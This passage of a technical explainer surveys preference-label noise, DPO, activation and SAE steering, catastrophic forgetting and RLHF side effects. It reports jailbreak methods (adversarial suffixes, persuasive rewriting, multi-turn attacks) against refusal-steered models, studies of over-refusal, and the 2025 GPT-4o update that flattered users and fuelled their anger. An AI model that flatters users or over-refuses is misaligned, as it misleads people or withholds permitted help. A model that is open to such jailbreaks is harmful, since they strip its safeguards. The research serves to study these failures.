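An agreement rate of 73% implies that a is about 0.84, so roughly 16% of individual labels would be wrong. But some disagreements are not mistakes, because one person may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one. More careful labelling would not produce a single right answer in those cases, and training on everyone's labels would favour the more common preference.

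Wrong labels gain a lot of influence in DPO once the model has learned to rank responses correctly, because the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model seems to rank wrongly. At a margin of 3 in favour of the better response, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of about 0.05. The same pair with its labels swapped has a margin of −3 and a weight of about 0.95, or 20 times as much.

If 16% of labels on similar pairs are wrong, the right and wrong labels balance at a margin of about log(0.84/0.16), or 1.7. With perfect labels, training could keep increasing the margin. Random errors at this rate therefore weaken the preference the model learns but do not reverse it. A systematic error, such as labellers consistently choosing longer responses, can teach the wrong preference however many labels the developer collects. Prolonged training can also make the model memorise individual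 wrong labels.

In RLHF, similar noise compresses the reward model's scores. The developer can partly compensate by lowering β, but this doesn't correct systematic errors.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Some of these pairs will be mislabelled, but in others the reward model may be wrong. Removing all of them would make the data more consistent with the reward model, including its mistakes.

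### Which half of a preference pair matters more?

The quality of the chosen response seems to matter most for DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches this conclusion from theory and experiments on several tasks, and finds that the quality of the rejected response matters less. Developers often try to create pairs with a large difference in quality, which, according to the paper, helps largely because the chosen responses in such pairs tend to be better.

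*AIR* (2025) supports this with a test that controlled for the score difference between the two responses in each pair. A pair scoring 9 and 7 has the same difference as one scoring 3 and 1, but gives the model a better response to learn from. Training with DPO on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an overall result 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, and a result 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

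In this test, the rejected responses in the high-scoring pairs were also better, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response. But it does show that a correct label is not enough. A labeller can correctly prefer one poor answer to another, and the pair may still teach the model little about writing a good one.

Improving the chosen responses may therefore help more than finding worse responses to reject. This also makes preference data more like SFT data, because both need a person or a model to produce good answers.

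Steering methods that learn from preferences have the same problems. If labellers consistently favour long answers, DSPA's table will mark features associated with short answers as ones to turn down.

### LoRA and steering with the same number of examples

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, May 2026) compared steering with fine-tuning, varying the number of examples for both. The steering method it tested, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), uses no SAE. SKOP starts with a difference-in-means vector from examples with and without the wanted behaviour, and adds it to the queries in the model's attention layers.

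Adding λr to a query changes how much attention goes to token a compared with token b according to

λr · (kₐ − k_b)/√d

where kₐ and k_b are the tokens' keys, d is the number of entries in each key and λ is the steering strength. A change in the wrong direction can make the model overlook something important in the prompt. In one example, ordinary query steering made the model claim that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza when it did.

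To prevent this, SKOP uses ordinary tasks to find the tokens that normally receive most of the attention. It then finds the main directions in which these tokens' keys differ from those of other tokens, and removes those directions from the steering vector. It does this only in the 20% of attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) where steering would disturb attention most.

Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives true and informative answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave both methods the same number of truthfulness examples, and SKOP did better at every number they tried. As the number of examples grew, LoRA's average score on four general tests kept falling, while SKOP's stayed fairly stable.

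The researchers also compared the methods at a single setting on two models. After steering or training for each of four behaviours, including truthfulness, they tested the models on instruction following, science, common sense and maths. The general scores below are averages over those tests.

| Method | Llama 8B: TruthfulQA | Llama 8B: general tests | Gemma 9B: TruthfulQA | Gemma 9B: general tests |
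|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Query steering without the correction | 66.1 | 26.6 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 50.0 |

Ordinary query steering damaged general ability more than LoRA did, so SKOP's advantage on the general tests came from its correction, not from steering itself.

For that correction, Luo and colleagues by default gave SKOP 4,000 extra examples of ordinary tasks, including 1,000 from GSM8K, a maths dataset that they also used as one of the general tests. About 1,000 examples in total were enough for most of the benefit, and even 250 helped substantially. But they trained LoRA only on the truthfulness examples. Mixing in ordinary tasks might have preserved more of the model's general ability, and would have made the comparison fairer.

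LoRA may also have had poor settings. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 75.2 to 29.0 with LoRA, a severe loss for a small update meant to make answers more truthful. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each behaviour but describe the LoRA set-up only as a standard configuration. They say they did not intend an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning.

SKOP also beat LoRA on the other three behaviours at the single setting, on both models, so its lead on the target is not limited to TruthfulQA. But the finding that LoRA gets worse with more examples comes from one task and one 8-billion-parameter model. Truthfulness may suit steering well because the model has often already learned the right answer. The result gives little reason to expect the same pattern when a developer wants to teach new facts or has a large, varied dataset.

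## What else changes when a feature is steered?

Steering a feature usually changes more than the intended behaviour. A mildly steered model may answer exam questions as well as before while its opinions on other subjects shift. Under strong steering, it starts getting ordinary questions wrong, including ones unrelated to the feature.

### The usable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, adding each feature's direction at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. At the extremes, the model sometimes became unusable.

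Within the range, the features often did what their labels suggested, but some also had side effects that the exam results would not reveal. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. Over the same range, the gender-bias feature described earlier raised the model's age-bias score by 13% and its gender-bias score by only 10%.

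Some side effects of steering were beneficial. Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives reduced bias on all nine measured dimensions, including a 17% drop in age bias, without lowering the model's accuracy on the bias test.

The estimates are noisy because the researchers drew only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it read the question, not just while it answered, which may have added side effects. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts had off-target effects similar to those of steering.

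Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test because they have no access to the model's activations. Later work on open models confirms that strong steering damages general ability and that milder steering may not. It does not confirm that one range of strengths suits every feature, a result that Anthropic also found surprising. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which tests simpler steering vectors, instead searches separately for each behaviour to find the setting that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of general ability within a fixed limit, then checks that setting on new questions.

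### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They fixed each feature's activation at 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. One feature increased refusals of unsafe prompts far more than the rest.

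For comparison, a system prompt told the model to avoid harmful content and to stop responding if a user kept trying to get around its rules. XSTest, in the table below, includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. GSM8K tests school maths.

| Set-up | Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
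|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Main refusal feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Main refusal feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Second refusal feature at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 34.4% | 57.5% | 76.9% |

The main feature stopped many more unsafe requests than the prompt did. Raising its value from 10 to 12 stopped another 5 percentage points of unsafe requests, but also wrongly refused another 28 points of safe ones.

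When the second feature was steered, the model refused about as many of WildGuard's safe requests as it did with the prompt, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests was nearly 10 percentage points higher. It was also less likely to refuse XSTest's harmless questions. Judged on refusals alone, steering this feature was arguably better than using this particular prompt. But steering reduced MMLU accuracy by 11 percentage points, while the prompt reduced it by less than one.

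Steering also lost its advantage over the system prompt in longer conversations. In one test, an attacking model had up to ten turns to lead Phi-3 Mini from innocent questions to a harmful one. It succeeded in 55.9% of conversations with the original model, 32.6% with the main feature at 12 and 29.4% with the system prompt.

### Why did accuracy fall?

The steered model did worse in every category of MMLU, including subjects such as maths that are unlikely to trigger a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues checked all of their general tests for refusals and found none, so the model scored lower because it answered wrongly. It also chose option C far more often than any other.

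MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the original score of 68.8% corresponds to knowing about 58% of the answers, and the score of 36.0% to about 15%. The model may still have stored the other facts, but it could no longer use them to pick the right option.

The SAE's imperfect copy of the activations did not cause the drop in accuracy either. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the SAE without changing any feature, MMLU accuracy was 66.5% and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly.

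Steering also did damage when the feature was unrelated to safety. The same search had found a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy, and amplifying it could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying refusal did. One steered answer credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism. Part of the explanation may be that they fixed the feature at a high level on every token, after only the sixth layer. Every later layer then received a refusal signal, even in the middle of an algebra problem, along with anything the feature's direction shared with the directions of other features.

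### How much damage does milder steering do?

The same study includes some gentler settings, which make steering look better. The researchers found two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B, and the table shows the one that did less damage.

| Level | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
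| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

At a steering strength of 1.5, the model refused 13 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts and lost about 2 points on MMLU. Between 2.5 and 3.0, refusals barely changed, but the model lost almost all of its ability to solve maths problems. MMLU scores reflected much less of this loss, so a developer who tuned the strength on multiple-choice questions alone could easily have set it too high.

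The paper's main text also reports that at 2.5 the model refused 60.65% of XSTest's safe prompts, but an appendix gives 8.0%. The higher figure is probably a copying error, since it is also the GSM8K score in the same row.

The steering strength needed depends on the attack. One kind of attack adds an automatically generated string of characters to a harmful request so that the model starts its response by agreeing. It worked on Phi-3 Mini 53.8% of the time. Fixing both of Phi's refusal features at 4 reduced this to 13.0%, and lowered the model's MMLU score by 3 points but not its GSM8K score. In another attack, a second language model kept rewriting the request in persuasive language. Fixing the main feature at 4 reduced this attack's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. Fixing it at 12 reduced the rate to 10.0%, but caused all the damage described above.

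### Changing a model's tone

Refusal may be unusually disruptive to switch on permanently. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 other instructions, mostly about style, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. It used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turned a written description of a behaviour into a set of SAE features and steering strengths. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and is one of the few studies of SAE steering on a large open model.

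The models had to reason through 171 MMLU questions while showing the requested behaviour. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for behaviour and for coherence.

| Method | 8B: behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy | 70B: behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
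| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. The damage was worst for styles that exam answers normally lack. The smaller model answered only 32.2% of the questions correctly when steered to be humorous, with an average coherence of 1.4, compared with 60.8% when steered to be concise.

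Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Their results support this, but the prompt had very little effect on behaviour, especially in the larger model, so it unsurprisingly did little harm. A better test would compare prompting and Auto Steer at settings that change behaviour by the same amount. The researchers tried only Auto Steer's default strength and acknowledge that a lower one might have preserved more accuracy.

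The accuracy score also counts a response as wrong if it never states its answer in the required format. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from rambling rather than bad reasoning. Both problems make the model less useful, but rambling might be easier to fix.

### Side effects that exam scores miss

Two studies looked beyond knowledge and coherence, but neither tested SAE features. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of finding and applying steering vectors, including difference-in-means, on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model towards answering harmful requests, or away from bias or invented facts, and measured the effects on 17 datasets.

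The summary measure of side effects was the root-mean-square change across all datasets unrelated to the target. It counts improvements as well as losses, because either means the edit affected something other than its target.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, and in moral and political judgements. Steering away from inventing facts made Gemma 2 2B more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning, so a side effect found in one model may be reversed in another.

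Reasoning scores stayed stable partly because of how Siu and colleagues chose their vectors. In their standard setup, they rejected any vector that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this check, side effects increased in most cases and often more than doubled.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied models that refuse too much, the opposite of the problem O'Brien and colleagues studied. For example, a safety-trained model may refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé asked whether steering could fix this without affecting the model's general ability, its refusal of openly harmful requests, or its refusal of harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safety training.

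The study tested difference-in-means, a linear classifier's direction, a vector trained on example responses, ReFT-r1, and a method that removes the overlap between the directions for justified and unjustified refusals. It left out SAEs because earlier studies had found them less effective, and one had found they often fail to isolate refusal in a feature.

Most methods made the models more helpful and left their general ability intact. The serious exception was the vector trained on examples, which cut Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The models still refused most openly harmful requests, but all four became less safe against jailbreaks, even though the researchers had designed these versions of the methods to preserve justified refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe responses to jailbreaks fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method.

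Goyal and Daumé think this happens because a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to the harmless requests than undisguised harmful ones did. If they are right, a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless questions will also encourage it to answer disguised harmful ones. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in an activation, so this evidence is only suggestive.

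There is independent evidence that ordinary ability tests can miss such a change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports that steering made jailbreaks more successful, while scores on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5 points, but in two of the six models MMLU scores changed by 8.5 and 12.3 points.

A good score on the target can also be misleading. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The models that developers want to steer have nearly always been fine-tuned.

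SAE features may not have exactly the same side effects as these vectors, but O'Brien and colleagues found a similar pattern. Turning up a refusal feature made the model refuse more jailbreaks but also more harmless questions. In both cases, the edit changed the model's general readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Can side effects be predicted?

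Testing every candidate feature on exams, social behaviour and jailbreaks would take a lot of computing time. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asks whether easily computed statistics about a feature can predict how large the side effects of steering it will be.

Duan measures two things. Stability is how consistently a feature affects the model's scores for the next token. If Δᵢ is the change in those scores for text i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all the texts, stability is the average of

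cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens, and that steering changes their scores by (2, 0) in one text and (0, 2) in another. The average change is (1, 1), and the stability is 0.71. If both changes were (2, 0), it would be 1.

Collateral spread measures spill-over inside the model. It is

C / E

where C is the average number of features in a later layer whose levels change by more than 0.05, and E is the average size of the change in the next-token scores. Dividing by E avoids penalising a feature merely for having a large effect.

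Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and trained a simple regression to predict the results. Its inputs included how similar a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours, how often it fires together with other features, and how much it directly changes the next-token scores. Duan then used the regression to rank features that were not in its training data, and compared the predicted clean features with the predicted messy ones on new text.

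The correlations in the table measure how closely the predicted order of the features matches the actual order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The spill-over correlations use the raw count C. An asterisk marks a difference between the clean and messy groups that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Correlation: stability | Correlation: spill-over | Stability: clean / messy | C/E: clean / messy |
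|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.21* | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.21* | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The predictions helped with both stability and spill-over only in GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. In Pythia-70M, they identified more stable features but did not clearly reduce spill-over. In Llama, they reduced spill-over by about a quarter but did not improve stability. The improvement in Gemma was only about 4%. Some of that may be because the two groups differed slightly in the size of their effects.

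The most useful statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2, features with close neighbours had more side effects, while in Llama the best single predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the next-token scores. A developer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features on their own model before they could predict the side effects of the rest. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the statistics still predicted side effects but became less reliable for choosing features.

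The clean-versus-messy comparison also uses a lenient version of stability that ignores the sign of each cosine. If a feature changes the scores by (3, 0) in one text and (−1, 0) in another, it promotes a word in the first text and suppresses it in the second. Its stability is still 1, the maximum, under the lenient version, but 0 under the signed version.

A larger limitation is that these measurements differ from practical steering. Duan added each direction once, at the last token, and did not generate whole responses. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed features at levels of 100 or more to change what a larger Gemma 2 model wrote. Duan repeated the comparison at other strengths only in GPT-2, where the advantage in spill-over shrank when the strength doubled. Nobody has yet shown that features with low spill-over in Duan's mild setting also preserve maths scores or resistance to jailbreaks when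 steered strongly enough to be useful.

### Steering only when it is needed

Much of the damage in Phi-3 Mini came from steering on questions that did not need it. Conditional steering applies the edit only to certain prompts or tokens. To decide when to steer, O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the prompt classifiers that many companies already run.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 5% of all others, and the main refusal feature is fixed at 12 only on flagged prompts. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the earlier figures imply that the model would refuse about 92% of unsafe prompts and 9% of safe ones, and score about 67% on MMLU. That is much better than steering on every prompt, but a developer with such a classifier could simply refuse every flagged prompt without steering. The case for combining the classifier with steering is stronger for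 borderline prompts, because a steered model can be more cautious than usual and still answer.

The measured benefits of selective steering come from ordinary steering vectors. Siu and colleagues applied their vectors only when a prompt's activations resembled those of prompts that called for the change. This was as effective at getting models to answer harmful requests as steering without any safeguard, and it had much smaller side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so steering switched on too often.

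*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) measures the benefit more clearly. Its gates adjust the steering strength to the context as the model writes. The figures below are average scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Attributes steered | Constant strength | With gates |
|---|---|---|
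| None | 70.7% | – |
| One | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Two | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Three | 39.2% | 61.2% |

With one attribute, such as writing in Arabic, the gates avoided about two thirds of the loss. They helped even more with several attributes at once, because the damage from constant steering grew quickly. Steering two attributes with gates still lowered the models' scores by almost 7 points.

A gate can also do more harm than constant steering. *GAPS* (2026) reports that gates kept Gemma 3 4B close to its normal MMLU performance over most of the range tested, but in Qwen 3 1.7B one gated method did worse than constant steering at high strengths. Adding a second gate, which selects individual activation entries to edit, helped at low and moderate strengths.

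*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that corrects only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary between honesty and dishonesty. In Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary text fell on the wrong side, and the unnecessary corrections lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's.

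When a developer wants less of something, edits like DSPA's change SAE features only where they are already active. But turning a feature up by fixing it at the same level everywhere also changes it where it was inactive. Anthropic suggested two alternatives that it had not yet tried: multiplying a feature's level, so that only active features change, and editing one feature only when another is active. Multiplying would probably not introduce a behaviour that the text does not already call for, because an inactive feature's level is zero and would stay at zero.

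## What else changes when a model is trained, and how do the side effects compare?

Training can damage a model's other abilities as badly as strong steering does. A developer can apply a steering edit to only some prompts, but retrained weights process every prompt, including those on subjects not covered in the training data. The amount of damage depends heavily on the training settings and the source of the training responses.

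### Forgetting after supervised fine-tuning

When a model loses earlier skills during new training, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is prone to it because its loss measures only how well the model predicts the example responses. A weight change that makes those responses more likely lowers the loss even if it makes the model worse at arithmetic, so the optimiser keeps the change.

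Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks at a time and tested them on the other two, as well as on maths and safety. The three tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For SFT, they had Llama 3.3 70B write example responses and kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used RLVR with the GRPO algorithm. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the other scores improved slightly.

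| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused much less forgetting in all six cases, and in three of them the model also learned more. The result doesn't directly apply to RLHF, though, because RLHF's reward model can cause problems of its own.

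### Why would reinforcement learning forget less?

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning responses the model writes itself during training. They also tested two other explanations, GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model and its comparison of each reward with a group average. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without the group comparison, learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases but still forgot little.

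The responses also have to be fairly recent. SFT on correct responses that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers generated a new set before each pass through the data, SFT reached a similar target score with little or no forgetting. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with DPO, occasional refreshing similarly gave most of the benefit of fully online training.

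Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more specific explanation. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, varying the settings for both SFT and GRPO. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. They found that they could predict forgetting from

KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. They measured this distance on prompts from the new task, so a developer could compute it without testing any old skills. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

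The classifier had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit with the same parity counted as correct. Suppose that for one picture of an even digit, the original model gives a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.19 to "8", 0.01 to "0" and 0.4 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning that rewards every even digit tends to keep the even answers in proportion, so "4" ends up at about 0.67 and "8" at about 0.32. An SFT dataset might instead label every even picture "0". Both methods solve the task, but the SFT labels train the model to give an answer that originally had a probability of only 0.01.

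Shenfeld and colleagues then constructed SFT labels that solved the task while staying as close as possible to the original model. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on the set of answers the model learns, not the algorithm.

On the chemistry task, offline preference training with SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though SimPO also trains on incorrect responses. DPO uses a reference model, which SimPO lacks, and this might have reduced forgetting, but the experiment did not include DPO.

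Other researchers have confirmed the difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning more often than they have confirmed that KL explains it. Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning moved the model's outputs further from those of the original model than SFT did, yet preserved more of its earlier abilities. In that study, the two methods caused similar forgetting while the model had learned little of the new task, but SFT caused more when the model was trained further.

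### Did the SFT models have bad settings?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from the choice of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each update). Developers usually pick the settings that score best on the new task, but several settings may score almost equally well on it and still differ widely in their effects on everything else.

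When they repeated the worst case in the table above, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, with a different SFT set-up, SFT matched GRPO's performance on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by about 1 point but kept the score on the general tests about 9 points higher.

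This contradicts Chen and colleagues' finding that a small learning rate could not reach the same target performance, but they compared only two learning rates, using SFT on the model's own earlier responses. It is less clear that the result overturns *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings for each method. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO in only one setting and mostly compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the model writes its own response, and a copy given the example answer shows which next tokens would have been better.

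The next table shows the results on Qwen 2.5 7B, with settings chosen by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on nine kinds of general ability.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks but not on the bar exam, so better tuning doesn't remove all of the advantage of on-policy data. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. The source of the examples also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a Gemma model forgot much more broadly when trained on a Qwen model's responses than another Qwen model did.

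Most of the lost points came from tests where the model has to write something, such as code, maths solutions or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests like MMLU stayed fairly stable, so MMLU alone can understate the damage from SFT. It also understated the damage from steering in O'Brien and colleagues' Llama model.

Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes gave a usable warning of severe forgetting. But on all three tasks, testing with only MMLU, a maths test and a refusal test led them to choose the same settings as testing with all nine categories.

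### Does LoRA protect the original model?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that LoRA learns less of a new task than full fine-tuning but preserves more of the model's earlier skills. The two results may be connected, because a method that changes the model less usually damages it less. To show that LoRA protects earlier skills better, rather than just learning less, a researcher would have to compare it with a full fine-tuning run that had learned the same amount.

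A low rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them. A LoRA trained at a high learning rate can therefore still change the weights a lot, as the heavy losses in Luo and colleagues' comparison with SKOP suggest. In the image classifier from *RL's Razor*, KL predicted forgetting much better than measures of how far the weights had moved did. Joshi and colleagues left low-rank training for later work, so it is unclear whether their milder settings would help LoRA as much as they helped full SFT.

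### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

A model can also forget to refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that this can happen even when a developer has no harmful intent. In one experiment, the researchers removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat for a single pass on the remaining 50,000 or so. Unlike the bad answers that cause emergent misalignment, these were mostly harmless, but they gave the model practice at complying and none at refusing.

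Training on maths can also make a model less safe and less helpful. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K with a wide range of settings. The further a model moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the lower it scored for both safety and helpfulness. Scores fell less for larger models.

### RLHF and the alignment tax

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2022 with InstructGPT. RLHF made the model better at following instructions but worse on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. This loss became known as the alignment tax. OpenAI reduced it by mixing text from GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning, which also penalized the model for predicting that text poorly.

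Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model much worse at other tasks. However, a model trained with RLHF can learn behaviour that nobody wanted because the reward model scores it highly. Longer answers and copied sentences were earlier examples, and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, is another. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will reward agreement, and the language model will learn to agree more often.

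This became a problem in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

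Adding a reward for user approval to the main reward could train a model to flatter, even if both rewards are useful. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.6 + 0.9w. The frank answer has the higher total when w is below about 0.57, and above that, training favours flattery.

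OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Scores on its evaluation datasets looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the model anyway. The trial may have been misleading for the same reason as the reward, since both counted users' approval as success.

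On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began the lasting fix, restoring the previous model from saved weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and did not publish results from training runs with each change removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the user ratings contributed.

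### How DPO can make refusals less likely

The earlier DPO example showed that the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it happens in real models.

They tested it on a task where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred word and one rejected word, and repeated this with ten prompts.

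| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
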